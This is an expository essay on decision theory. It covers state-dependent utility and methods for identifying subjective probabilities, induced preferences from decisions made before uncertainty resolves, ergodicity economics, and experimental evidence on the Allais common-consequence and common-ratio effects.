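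Redescribing each prize to include its state makes the probabilities no easier to find if we leave out the impossible acts. No prize then occurs in two states, so we can double the utility of everything that happens in one state, halve that state's probability, and rescale the other states' probabilities and utilities to keep the ranking of acts the same. Each prize still has a single utility, so requiring a prize to be worth the same in every state doesn't narrow down the probabilities. Savage discussed the case of Mr. Smith in letters to Aumann and, as Tsakas recounts, called the problem serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

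### Prize-state lotteries

One remedy is to ask the agent about prizes and states together. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, consider a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or on television. If the forecast gives a 15 percent chance of rain, going to the stadium is a lottery over prize-state pairs, with a 15 percent chance of watching there in rain and an 85 percent chance of watching there in fine weather. Watching on television is a similar lottery, and the fan can say in advance which lottery would be better under that forecast. Karni and Schmeidler assume that the fan can also compare lotteries with different chances of rain, and so can compare the stadium in rain with television in fine weather. Each prize only needs to be available in some of the states.

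These extra comparisons determine the relative size of utilities in different states. For the traveller with the umbrella and sunglasses, choices among acts show that an umbrella in rain contributes 5 to an act's worth for every 4 that sunglasses in sun contribute. Suppose that getting nothing is equally good in either weather, and that the traveller is indifferent between having sunglasses in sun for certain and a lottery that gives an umbrella in rain with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The utilities of the umbrella in rain and the sunglasses in sun are then in the ratio 10 to 8. Dividing the contributions by the utilities gives 5/10 for rain and 4/8 for sun, so the traveller thinks them equally likely. A second traveller might make the same choices among acts but be indifferent when the chance of the umbrella is only 0.4. The utilities are then 10 and 4, the quotients are 1/2 and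 1, and this traveller gives rain a probability of 1/3.

The calculation assumes a consistency axiom, under which the agent ranks prizes within any one state the same way whether choosing among acts or among prize-state lotteries. It also requires that, in every state, the agent prefer some prize to another. Baccelli describes a political expert who expects a candidate to win but thinks the victory would be such a disaster that no payment would matter to her afterwards. She would stake nothing on the result she expects, just as if she thought it impossible. Prize-state lotteries could reveal her belief only if they included a prize she would still care about after the candidate won.

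Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, use less information. They ask for the agent's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and require these to be consistent with the agent's actual preferences. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, adapts this method from lotteries over prizes to continuous outcomes. But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) argues that the method does not guarantee a unique probability, because the hypothetical distribution is arbitrary. If h_s is the hypothetical probability of state s, the hypothetical choices reveal h_s u_s and the actual choices reveal p_s u_s. Dividing the second by the first gives p_s/h_s, so any answer for p depends on the assumption that the agent reasoned with h. The same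 paper finds that a more developed version of Karni and Schmeidler's system does give a unique probability.

The drawback is that an observer has to trust hypothetical answers. Karni and Schmeidler concede that it is hard to imagine anyone choosing between the stadium in rain and television in sunshine. But they argue that people do reveal some such preferences. For example, a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes the probabilities of living to various ages.

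### A proxy

Tsakas proposes a method that uses ordinary bets. A man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery will mislead us about her beliefs. If she is indifferent about paying $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed, the usual calculation puts her probability of recovery at 0.9. This is correct only if a dollar is worth the same to her either way.

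Now suppose he is eligible for a trial of a new drug, and his wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and will otherwise get a placebo. She now bets on which treatment he received rather than on his recovery, and is paid only if he recovers. She then receives every prize in the same state of his health, so the special value of money in that state cancels out. Her bets imply a probability of 0.8 that he received the drug if he recovers. Similar bets that pay only if he remains paralysed imply a probability of 0.4 that he received the drug in that case.

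Let r be her probability that he recovers, given that he enters the trial. Her overall probability that he receives the drug must be 0.5, so

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

and r = 0.25. The probability that he receives the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Since half of all patients get the placebo, his chance of recovery on the placebo is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which is also her belief about his chances without the trial. The rescaling that defeated ordinary bets fails here, because any other value of r would move the overall chance of the drug away from the known 50%.

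Choices cannot verify most of what this method assumes. The wife must not care which treatment he received once she knows his health, so a drug with serious side effects would be unsuitable. The placebo must leave her original belief unchanged, and she must accept the announced probability of 50%. She must also believe that the treatment is correlated with recovery, because otherwise every value of r would fit. Her choices can test this last condition if the first holds. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption about one variable with a more plausible assumption about another. If the placebo effect is a concern, the observer could instead use a gene that half of all men carry and that affects only recovery.

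### Agents who violate independence

Baccelli disputes two views that were widely held: that the problem affects every model of belief equally, and that choices can reveal beliefs only if the agent can influence which state occurs. The argument depends on agents who use more than one set of probabilities.

Suppose someone thinks the chance of an injury lies anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, and values each act by its lowest expected utility over that range. The agent uses 0.4 for acts that turn out worse in injury than in health, and 0.2 for acts that turn out better. This violates the independence axiom, because mixing two acts with opposite weaknesses can protect the agent against both. To disguise these beliefs, an observer would have to multiply all the probabilities of injury by some number x and all those of health by some number y, and divide the utilities to match. The results must still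 add up to 1 at both ends of the range:

0.4x + 0.6y = 1 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 1.

The only solution is x = y = 1, so the range of beliefs is unique. For an expected utility maximizer who thinks the chance is exactly 0.4, we have only the first equation, which has infinitely many solutions.

Mononen proves a general version for any finite number of states. Beliefs are unique exactly when the agent is uncertain about the relative likelihood of every pair of states that matter, meaning that the set of probabilities has the largest dimension possible. If the agent is sure of an event's probability, choices don't identify how the agent divides probability between that event and its complement. An agent who satisfies the independence axiom never meets the uniqueness condition when two or more states matter. Even when an agent meets it, some decision rules leave the utilities partly undetermined. If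 the agent also adds a penalty or bonus to each candidate probability, choices determine the differences in utility within each state on a common scale, but not whether a prize in one state is better than a prize in another.

In the most cautious case, the agent considers every probability from 0 to 1, so they judge an insurance contract by the state that leaves them worse off. They buy cover until injury and health are equally good. Their purchase shows which payment in injury is as good for them as a given payment in health, which bets alone could not show about Mr. Smith.

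Mononen gives a counterexample to Baccelli's own proposition that the utilities are unique whenever the agent uses as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The agent in the example values payments x₁ and x₂ in two states at 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, but uses probabilities 1 and 0 for the act that pays nothing in either state. This exception doesn't affect any choice, because that act is worth zero under any probabilities. The agent is therefore an ordinary expected utility maximizer with undetermined beliefs. Baccelli's proposition excludes probabilities of zero, but replacing 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1 gives the same result. Mononen avoids the problem by counting only probabilities that affect the agent's choices.

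A unique set of probabilities may still not measure only belief. Baccelli notes that a wide range may reflect dislike of uncertainty as well as lack of knowledge. He also notes that the argument assumes that a prize's utility in a given state does not depend on the act that produced it. *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility* (Hill, 2019) offers a model that separates imprecise beliefs from imprecise or state-dependent tastes. As Mononen describes it, Hill's approach assumes that the best and worst acts have the same utility in every state, so it too needs something with constant utility.

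## Decisions made before the uncertainty resolves

The people in the examples so far chose a gamble and then waited for the result. Often people have to make other decisions while they wait. Someone who may win a holiday has to decide whether to book time off work, and someone hoping for a promotion has to decide how much to save. An agent that must make such a decision before a lottery resolves can rank lotteries in a way that violates the independence axiom, even if it maximizes expected utility throughout.

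### Packing for an unknown destination

Suppose a traveller has won a trip, either to the tropics or to the Arctic, and has a suitcase that holds light clothes or warm clothes but not both. The worth of the trip depends on what is in the suitcase:

| Packed | Tropical trip | Arctic trip | Even chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light clothes | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Warm clothes | 4 | 10 | 7 |

Suppose two trips call for different clothes, and each is worth 10 to a traveller who knows the destination and can pack for it. If the trips are equally likely and the traveller has to pack before finding out which it will be, warm clothes are the better choice and the lottery is worth 7. This violates independence, which requires an even lottery between two equally good trips to be worth as much as either trip, which is 10.

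A strict preference can also reverse. Suppose there is a shorter arctic trip, worth 9 with warm clothes and 1 with light ones. The traveller prefers the tropical trip, by 10 to 9. But if we mix each half and half with the full arctic trip, the tropical mixture is worth 7 and the all-arctic mixture 9.5, because warm clothes suit both arctic trips.

If the traveller learns the destination before packing, the even lottery is worth 10 instead of 7, so the information is worth 3. This is also the amount by which the lottery falls short of what independence requires.

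### Why mixtures lose value

Let u(x, a) be the utility of prize x after preparatory action a. An agent who chooses the best action in advance values a lottery p at

V(p) = max over a of Σ p(x)u(x, a).

Economists call the resulting ranking of lotteries an induced preference because it comes from the agent's underlying preferences together with the need to act early.

For any fixed action the sum is linear in the probabilities, as in ordinary expected utility. The maximum is not. Take a mixture r = αp + (1−α)q, and let a be the best action for r. Then

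V(r) = αΣ p(x)u(x, a) + (1−α)Σ q(x)u(x, a) ≤ αV(p) + (1−α)V(q),

because a may not be the best action for p, or for q, taken alone. A function with this property is convex. The two sides are equal only when a single action is best for both p and q. The right-hand side is what the mixture would be worth if the agent learned, before acting, which of the two lotteries it faced. The shortfall therefore always equals the value of that information, and it is never negative.

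If t is the probability of the tropical trip, light clothes are worth 2 + 8t and warm clothes are worth 10 − 6t. As t rises from 0 to 1, V falls linearly from 10 to about 6.6 at t = 4/7, where the two are worth the same, and then rises linearly back to 10. The traveller satisfies the independence axiom among lotteries that call for the same clothes and violates it only in comparisons where the best choice of clothes changes.

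Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, notes that early decisions make induced preferences quasiconvex, which means that a mixture is never better than the better of its two components. This matters in game theory because a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', may require a player to randomize between strategies. A player with strictly quasiconvex preferences would prefer one of those strategies to the mixture, so the usual proof that an equilibrium exists fails.

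### Outcomes as pairs of trip and clothing

Expected utility applies again if we describe each outcome as a pair of destination and clothes. The utilities are 10 for (tropical, light), 4 for (tropical, warm), 10 for (arctic, warm) and 2 for (arctic, light), and a lottery's value is the probability-weighted sum of these utilities. Packing warm clothes for the even lottery gives (tropical, warm) and (arctic, warm) a probability of ½ each, for a total of ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7.

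Under this description, "the tropical trip for certain" becomes (tropical, light), and "the arctic trip for certain" becomes (arctic, warm). An even mixture of these two pairs is worth 10, as independence requires. But only a traveller who learns the destination before packing can get this mixture, because it contains light clothes in one branch and warm clothes in the other. The lottery worth 7 is a different one, in which the traveller packs before learning the destination.

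The same repair worked for the umbrella, whose value depended on the weather. The missing part of the outcome was a fact about the world in that case, but here it is the agent's own choice, so it changes with the lottery on offer. An observer who records only destinations will find no fixed utility for a trip, even though the traveller's tastes never change.

### What an observer can recover

The theory of induced preferences comes mainly from two papers, Kreps and Porteus's *Temporal von Neumann–Morgenstern and Induced Preferences* (1979) and Machina's *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (1984). Their results matter for economics because people usually want income for what it buys. A person may satisfy every axiom of expected utility for lotteries over lifetime consumption and still violate independence for lotteries over income, because they must decide how much to spend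 before they know what they will earn.

Machina also concluded that the ranking of lotteries alone is not enough to recover the utility function that goes with each action. One difficulty is that the ranking doesn't reveal actions that are never worth taking. In the packing example, suppose the traveller could also take a few clothes of each kind, which would make either trip worth 6. Since V never falls below about 6.6, the traveller would never do this, and no choice among lotteries would reveal the option. Manea (2008), in *Unique induced preference representations*, shows that an observer can recover the full set of utilities under three restrictions: no action is redundant, no two actions lead to the same ranking of lotteries, and no action removes all risk.

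### When the uncertainty resolves

In the packing example, it matters when the agent learns the result. Two lotteries can give the same prizes with the same probabilities and differ only in whether the agent learns the result before or after acting. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, describe someone who may receive a promotion and a large raise in several years. Someone who learns now that the raise is coming can spend more right away by saving less or borrowing, but someone who doesn't yet know risks ending up in debt by spending more now.

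People may also care when they learn an outcome, even if they can do nothing with the news. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution*, imagine a doctoral student who has taken the final exams and is about to spend a month in France. The student can learn the result before leaving or on returning. The trip will go ahead either way, but some students would want to know at once and others would rather wait.

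Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, had already modeled such preferences. Let z be the expected utility of the student's future after the trip, and let a function Φ convert z into its worth today. If the student hears the result now, we apply Φ to each possible z and then average. If the student hears later, we average first and then apply Φ. The student therefore prefers early news if Φ is convex, prefers late news if Φ is concave, and is indifferent if Φ is linear. Suppose that passing gives z = 10, failing gives z = 0, the two are equally likely, and Φ(z) = z²/10. Hearing now is worth ½Φ(10) + ½Φ(0) = 5, while hearing later is worth Φ(5) = 2.5.

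An outsider may not be able to tell this student from one who can act on the news. Suppose a second student can prepare mentally for life after the exam at any level a, which multiplies the worth of the future by a/5 and subtracts a²/10. The best level for a given z is a = z, and the result is z²/5 − z²/10 = z²/10, which is the same Φ. Ergin and Sarver prove more generally that, under their axioms, any preference for early news can be represented as the result of an unobserved action between the two dates. They credit Kreps and Porteus's 1979 paper with an earlier version of this interpretation. A preference for late news cannot arise this way, since someone who acts optimally on free information never loses by having it sooner.

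Why people want early news can matter in practice. Ergin and Sarver discuss families who rank schools without knowing which ones have a place for their child. One family may want to hear early so that it can buy a house near the right school. Another may want to hear early to avoid the effort of comparing schools that turn out to be full. Running the same admissions process a few months earlier would help the first family but not the second, which needs to know which schools have places before it submits a ranking.

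Chew and Epstein show how timing bears on the independence axiom. They assume that the agent is consistent, meaning that if it will prefer lottery A to lottery B next year, then this year it prefers an early coin toss between A and C to one between B and C. Suppose the agent is also indifferent to when uncertainty resolves. Postponing both tosses until next year then leaves their value unchanged, so by consistency the agent will prefer the mixture of A and C to the mixture of B and C next year. This is the independence axiom, so a consistent agent who violates it must care when uncertainty resolves. The packing traveller cares because early news is worth 3.

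Caring about timing doesn't by itself violate independence. The student with the convex Φ satisfies independence among lotteries that all resolve now and among those that all resolve later, but has no single utility function for final results that covers both. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, defends this combination as rational. Someone who values hope may want uncertainty to last, and Faria argues that a model should represent this as an attitude to time instead of adding hope to the list of prizes. In the Kreps–Porteus model, such a person still carries out their earlier plans and gives up only the principle of compound lotteries, which equates two-stage gambles with one-stage ones.

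Economists have another reason to allow a preference about when uncertainty resolves. Under standard expected utility, the curvature of one function determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption from year to year, although these seem to be separate traits. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) observe that standard models cannot separate them while also keeping the agent consistent over time and indifferent to timing.

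Experimental evidence suggests that most people do not care when uncertainty resolves, but some care a great deal. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) used real-effort tasks instead of money so that subjects could not gain by planning how to spend early winnings. On average, subjects gave up 4.52 percent of their total consumption to resolve all uncertainty immediately. Most were indifferent, and a minority with strong preferences accounted for most of this average.

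### The value of information

Some people have used examples like the packing lottery to argue that the independence axiom ignores the value of information. They say that uncertainty makes it harder to prepare, so a rational agent should count it as a disadvantage, and that the size of this disadvantage need not be proportional to the probabilities.

Suppose a trip is worth $2,000 to someone and a course of driving lessons is worth $1,850. The trip requires $100 of paperwork, which must be finished before the prize draw. If the prize is certain, the person prefers the trip, which is worth $1,900 after the paperwork, to the lessons. If the draw gives only a half chance of the prize, the trip is worth ½ × $2,000 − $100 = $900 and the lessons are worth $925. The preference reverses, although we mixed both prizes with the same chance of nothing.

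Defenders of the axiom reply that the example misspecifies the options. "The trip" is not a complete outcome, because it leaves out whether the person has done the paperwork. The full certain prize is (trip, paperwork), worth $1,900. An even mixture of this with (nothing, no paperwork) is worth $950, which is more than the $925 for the lessons, as independence requires. But the person in the example faces an even mixture of (trip, paperwork) and (nothing, paperwork), which is worth $900 because the paperwork costs $100 in both cases. The $50 difference is the value of learning the result of the draw before starting the paperwork, which expected utility theory takes into account.

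The objectors reply that if outcomes have to include every preparation the person might make, a simple choice between two prizes becomes a choice among an enormous number of combinations. Outcomes might also have to include the knowledge of which options were on offer. No outcome would then appear in two different choices, and the axiom would not constrain any real decision.

I think the reply works for preparations but not for every detail that could be added to an outcome. We can observe whether a person has done the paperwork or packed warm clothes, and the same pair of preparation and result can occur in many different lotteries, so the axiom still makes testable predictions. Given the four utilities in the packing example, it predicts that the traveller will switch to light clothes when the chance of the tropical trip passes 4/7. If the added detail is the knowledge of having faced a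 particular choice, no other choice can produce the same outcome, so no such test is possible.

The longer description takes more work to use, and how much more depends on the time between the choice and the draw. A person may have many decisions to make over several months, and leaving them out of the outcomes can lead to serious errors. If the draw follows immediately, there is nothing to prepare, so the value of planning cannot explain a violation of independence.

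### Ergodicity economics

A different objection comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. Its supporters argue that because a person lives through only one sequence of gambles, they should judge a gamble by how fast their wealth would grow over time, not by the average over all possible results. For example, if a fair coin raises your wealth by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails, the average result is a gain of 5 percent per toss. But one head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if you stake everything on each of a long series of tosses, you will almost certainly lose about 5 percent per toss.

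*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent who maximizes growth violates independence and is rational to do so. The growth rate is the average change in the logarithm of wealth when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, and the average change in wealth when they are fixed sums of money. The right way to value a gamble therefore depends on the process the agent is in, and according to the essay, the axiom forbids this dependence.

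If we hold the process fixed, the violation disappears. Suppose that every available gamble multiplies wealth by some random factor R. The growth maximizer ranks gambles by

E[ln R] = Σ p(R) ln R,

which is linear in the probabilities. This is expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, so independence holds. The coin scores ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.05, and the agent refuses to stake everything on it. A commenter on the essay makes a similar argument: the agent's preferences over final wealth stay the same, and a change of environment alters only which distributions of wealth its actions lead to.

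The author replied that the growth maximizer and the logarithmic agent behave differently when payoffs are fixed sums. Suppose someone with $100 can take an even chance of winning $60 or losing $50. The growth maximizer accepts because the average gain is $5. The logarithmic agent refuses because taking the gamble is equivalent to having √(160 × 50), or about $89, for certain, which is less than the $100 it already has. The choices do differ, as the author says, but the growth maximizer's utility function is linear in this setting, so its choices satisfy independence too. The commenter added that the two agents behave almost alike when each bet is small compared with wealth, and that an agent who ignores risk may well be ruined if the bets are large.

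A violation could arise only if the agent mixed gambles from different processes. The essay proposes such a case, in which A and B are each mixed with a third gamble C. The agent applies the logarithm to the whole mixture if C is proportional to wealth, and the linear rule if C pays fixed sums, so its choice between A and B can depend on C. Following this rule would violate independence, but I don't see how the goal of growth supports the rule. The mixture selects one gamble, and only that gamble's process then runs. If the agent gets A, its wealth grows at the same rate whatever C would have been. The essay also suggests that a C worth ten million euros would act as a safety net and justify more risk in choosing between A and B. That would be true if C were added to A, but in a mixture the agent gets only one of them.

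Another commenter argued that the theory violates completeness instead, since no single transformation suits both proportional and fixed-sum gambles. The author replied by using a different transformation for each. The agent then has one growth rate in logarithms and another in dollars, and still needs a way to compare them.

Growth maximizers do have induced preferences in one respect, because they must choose their stake before each toss. With the coin above, staking a quarter of one's wealth maximizes growth, at about 0.6 percent per toss. Suppose that before each toss someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time and one that lands heads 40 percent of the time. A bettor who doesn't know which coin it is still faces an even chance of heads and still stakes a quarter. A bettor who knows can stake 70 percent on the first coin and nothing on the second, for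 average growth of about 2.4 percent per toss.

The essay offers two explanations of why people prefer to bet at known odds. One is that they can then choose the right stake, and the example of the two coins supports this. The other is that, for a fixed stake, growth is a concave function of the probability of winning, so uncertainty about the odds lowers average growth. But the essay's own formula, p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f) for a stake f, is linear in p, so uncertainty about p does not lower average growth when the stake is fixed. The whole advantage of knowing the odds comes from being able to change the stake.

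## The Allais choices and what experiments show

So far, the apparent violations have disappeared once we described outcomes more fully, by adding the state of the world or the agent's preparations. In 1953 Allais published two examples that are harder to explain this way. The prizes are sums of money, the draw can immediately follow the choice, and the states can be numbered tickets that nobody has reason to care about.

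### The common-consequence choices

Suppose someone can choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many people take the sure million. Replacing an 89 percent chance of $1 million with an 89 percent chance of nothing in both options leaves a choice between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Many people who took the sure million now prefer the chance of $5 million. Economists call this the common-consequence effect because the two options in each pair share the same consequence with a probability of 89 percent.

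We can write the options as prizes on 100 equally likely tickets, as Savage did:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| 11% chance of $1M | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5M | $0 | $5M | $0 |

The sure million and the gamble pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do the two smaller chances. On tickets 1 to 11, the 11 percent chance of $1 million pays the same as the sure million, and the 10 percent chance of $5 million pays the same as the gamble. The sure-thing principle therefore requires anyone who prefers the sure million to the gamble to prefer the 11 percent chance of $1 million to the 10 percent chance of $5 million. The independence axiom requires the same, because each option gives, with probability 0.11, either $1 million or a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million.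 With the remaining probability of 0.89, both options in the first pair give $1 million and both options in the second give nothing.

No utility function fits both popular choices. For any u, preferring the sure million means

u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.89u($1M) + 0.01u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($1M) from both sides leaves

0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0).

Preferring the 10 percent chance of $5 million means

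0.10u($5M) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides gives the opposite inequality. Risk aversion doesn't help, because the argument puts no restriction on the shape of u.

In the probability triangle, the sure million is at (0, 0) and the gamble it is paired with is at (0.01, 0.10). The two options with smaller chances of winning are at (0.89, 0) and (0.90, 0.10). The line segment joining the options in each pair has slope 10. An expected utility maximizer whose indifference lines are steeper than that prefers the safer option in both pairs, and one whose lines are flatter prefers the riskier option in both.

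Allais chose a certain prize and enormous sums because he expected the complementarity between outcomes to be strongest under those conditions. In the first choice, taking the gamble means a 1 percent chance of losing an otherwise certain fortune, whereas in the later choice the person will probably get nothing anyway.

### The common-ratio choices

Allais's other example keeps the prizes fixed and scales down the probabilities. In the best-known version, people choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000. Each new option is the corresponding original one mixed with a 75 percent chance of nothing, so the axiom again requires the same preference in both pairs.

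With u(0) = 0, choosing a sure 3,000 over an 80 percent chance of 4,000 implies u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Choosing a 20 percent chance of 4,000 over a 25 percent chance of 3,000 implies 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000). Multiplying the second inequality by four gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, derive the same contradiction and show that a utility function that includes regret can fit both choices.

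The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put this version to 95 people in a study published in 1979, using hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds. Eighty percent chose the sure 3,000, and 65 percent chose the 20 percent chance of 4,000, so at least 45 percent made both choices. They also gave 72 people a common-consequence problem with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500. In the first choice, 82 percent preferred a sure 2,400 to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of 2,500, a 66 percent chance of 2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second choice replaced a 66 percent chance of 2,400 with a 66 percent chance of nothing in both options, and 83 percent preferred the resulting 33 percent chance of 2,500 to a 34 percent chance of 2,400.

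Kahneman and Tversky attributed these choices to the appeal of certainty. But in the usual examples, the certain option is also the only one that guarantees a prize, so people may choose it to avoid receiving nothing. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) separated the two explanations in laboratory experiments. With Allais's prizes, one could do this by replacing the 89 percent chance of $1 million that both options share with an 89 percent chance of $8 million. Neither option is then certain, but the safer one still guarantees at least $1 million. The experiments supported an aversion to receiving nothing and gave little or no evidence that certainty mattered in itself.

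### When the effect appears and when it reverses

From here on, the Allais pattern means choosing the safer option in the original pair and the riskier one in the altered pair. The reverse pattern, riskier and then safer, violates the axiom just as much.

Two surveys of the literature compare how often people show each pattern. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed experiments on the common-consequence effect from 29 articles. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, did the same for the common-ratio effect, with 39 articles and 14,909 pairs of choices. They sorted the experimental designs by which pattern, if either, clearly outnumbered the other:

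| Effect | Designs | Allais pattern | Neither | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence | 81 | 46.9% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Common ratio | 143 | 59.4% | 30.1% | 10.5% |

The way the options are described makes a large difference to what people choose. In a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk, 236 people faced Allais's common-consequence problem in its usual form, and 43.6 percent showed the Allais pattern, against 6.8 percent for the reverse. Another 212 people saw the same prizes and overall probabilities presented as a gamble in several stages, and only 10.8 percent showed the Allais pattern, against 17 percent for the reverse. Across all the experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that presenting the options as simple probabilities makes the Allais pattern 13.5 percentage points more common. A staged gamble makes it easy to see what the two options share, much as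 Samuelson's coin does. Many people apparently follow Samuelson's reasoning when they can see the stages but don't work them out from a list of probabilities.

The size of the prizes matters too. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested a representative sample of the Dutch population with Allais's probabilities. When the top prize was several million hypothetical dollars, 33.9 percent showed the Allais pattern. When it was about $28, 18.5 percent did so for real money and 15.4 percent for hypothetical money. Among students in the laboratory, only 6 of 74 violated the axiom in either direction when playing for small real prizes. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that hypothetical payment adds about 10 percentage points to the share with the Allais pattern, but once they allow for similarities between experiments from the same article, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

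The effect is also stronger when the middle prize is close to the top one, as in Kahneman and Tversky's study, where the two prizes were 2,400 and 2,500. That study's figures are slightly inconsistent, because when Blavatskyy and colleagues used the published percentages to calculate how many people showed the reverse pattern, they got minus three. Leaving the study out barely changed their results.

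The reverse pattern tends to appear when the probabilities of the best and worst prizes in the gamble are about equal. Allais's gamble moves 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize, ten to the top prize and one to nothing. In the altered pair, people therefore compare an 11 percent chance of the middle prize with a 10 percent chance of the top prize. The chances look almost the same, and the larger prize is tempting. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues instead used a gamble with a 20 percent chance of the top prize and a 25 percent chance of nothing. Of 155 people, 3.2 percent showed the Allais pattern and 56.2 percent the reverse.

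In tests of the common-ratio effect, the Allais pattern is more likely when the experimenter divides the probabilities by a larger number. It is also more likely when the prizes are high and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the options are listed as simple probabilities.

Blavatskyy and colleagues conclude that the Allais paradox is fragile, and this is true of the direction of the violations. Their conclusion is less reassuring for expected utility theory, because only 41 percent of the people in Baillon's experiment made choices consistent with the independence axiom. People can therefore violate the axiom as badly in a design that reverses the effect as in Allais's own.

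### How noise can imitate the effect

People often choose differently when they face the same two options twice. If choices contain random errors, someone with expected utility preferences will sometimes show the Allais pattern, and in common-ratio problems will show it more often than the reverse pattern.

Under logit choice, a standard model of such errors, the probability of choosing the safer option is 1/(1 + e^(−d/s)), where d is its expected utility minus that of the riskier option and s is the scale of the noise. Suppose d is 0.4 when the choice is between a sure 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of 4,000, and s is 0.2. The person then chooses the sure 3,000 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88 percent. Dividing both probabilities of winning by four also divides d by four, to 0.1, but leaves s unchanged, so the person chooses the safer option only 62 percent of the time. If the errors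 are independent, the Allais pattern appears in 0.88 × 0.38, or 33 percent, of pairs of choices, and the reverse pattern in 0.12 × 0.62, or 7 percent. An experimenter who compared these rates would report a strong common-ratio effect.

Common-consequence problems don't create this imbalance. As derived earlier, the safer option's lead is the same in both pairs, 0.11u($1M) − 0.10u($5M) − 0.01u($0). With a lead of 0.4 and the same noise, each of the two patterns that violate the axiom would appear about 10.5 percent of the time. Noise can therefore explain why people violate the axiom, but it can explain why one violation is more common than the other only if people make more errors in one pair than in the other.

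Whether noise produces a common-ratio effect also depends on where it enters the model. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) compare the model above, which adds an error to the value of each lottery, with one in which the utility function varies from choice to choice and the person maximizes expected utility exactly each time. In the second model, dividing the probabilities by four does not change how any given utility function ranks the options, so the safer option should be equally popular in both pairs. They argue that the second model better describes a noisy expected utility maximizer, because adding an independent error to every lottery produces rankings that almost always violate independence.

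They also propose testing whether the majority choice changes, which works for both models. In the logit example it doesn't change, since 88 and 62 percent are both above half. The safer option's share falls from 80 to 35 percent in Kahneman and Tversky's data, so the majority choice changes there. Among the 143 common-ratio designs, the majority choice changes in Allais's direction in 41 percent and in the reverse direction in 7 percent.

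The majority test is less reliable when people have different tastes. Suppose the noise scale is 0.2, the safer option leads by 0.6 for 60 percent of a group, and it trails by 2.4 for the rest. Everyone has expected utility preferences, but the safer option's share falls from 57 percent to 43 percent when we divide the probabilities by four. Noise of this kind still can't cut the group's share by more than half, because people who lean towards the safer option will keep choosing it at least half the time, and people who lean against it will choose it slightly more often than before. Starting from 80 percent, the share should stay at or above 40 percent. Kahneman and Tversky found 35 percent, although with 95 people a difference of five points could be chance.

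Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a permissive test, which allows for every mixture of tastes and errors, will almost never detect a real violation. They simulated noisy choices by people whose preferences violate the axiom. The permissive test rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, and the majority test in 9,727. I think this shows that the permissive test is weak, but it doesn't rule out the mixture of tastes in any particular experiment.

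### Asking for amounts instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024) by asking 900 people online to state amounts of money. With the prizes above, a participant would state the sure sum they consider as good as an 80 percent chance of 4,000, then the sum that, received with a 25 percent chance, is as good as a 20 percent chance of 4,000. Expected utility requires the two sums to be equal. Someone with a real preference for the Allais pattern would name a larger second sum. Errors can push either answer up or down, so under common assumptions they should not favour one direction. The study found large differences between individuals but no systematic preference for the Allais pattern.

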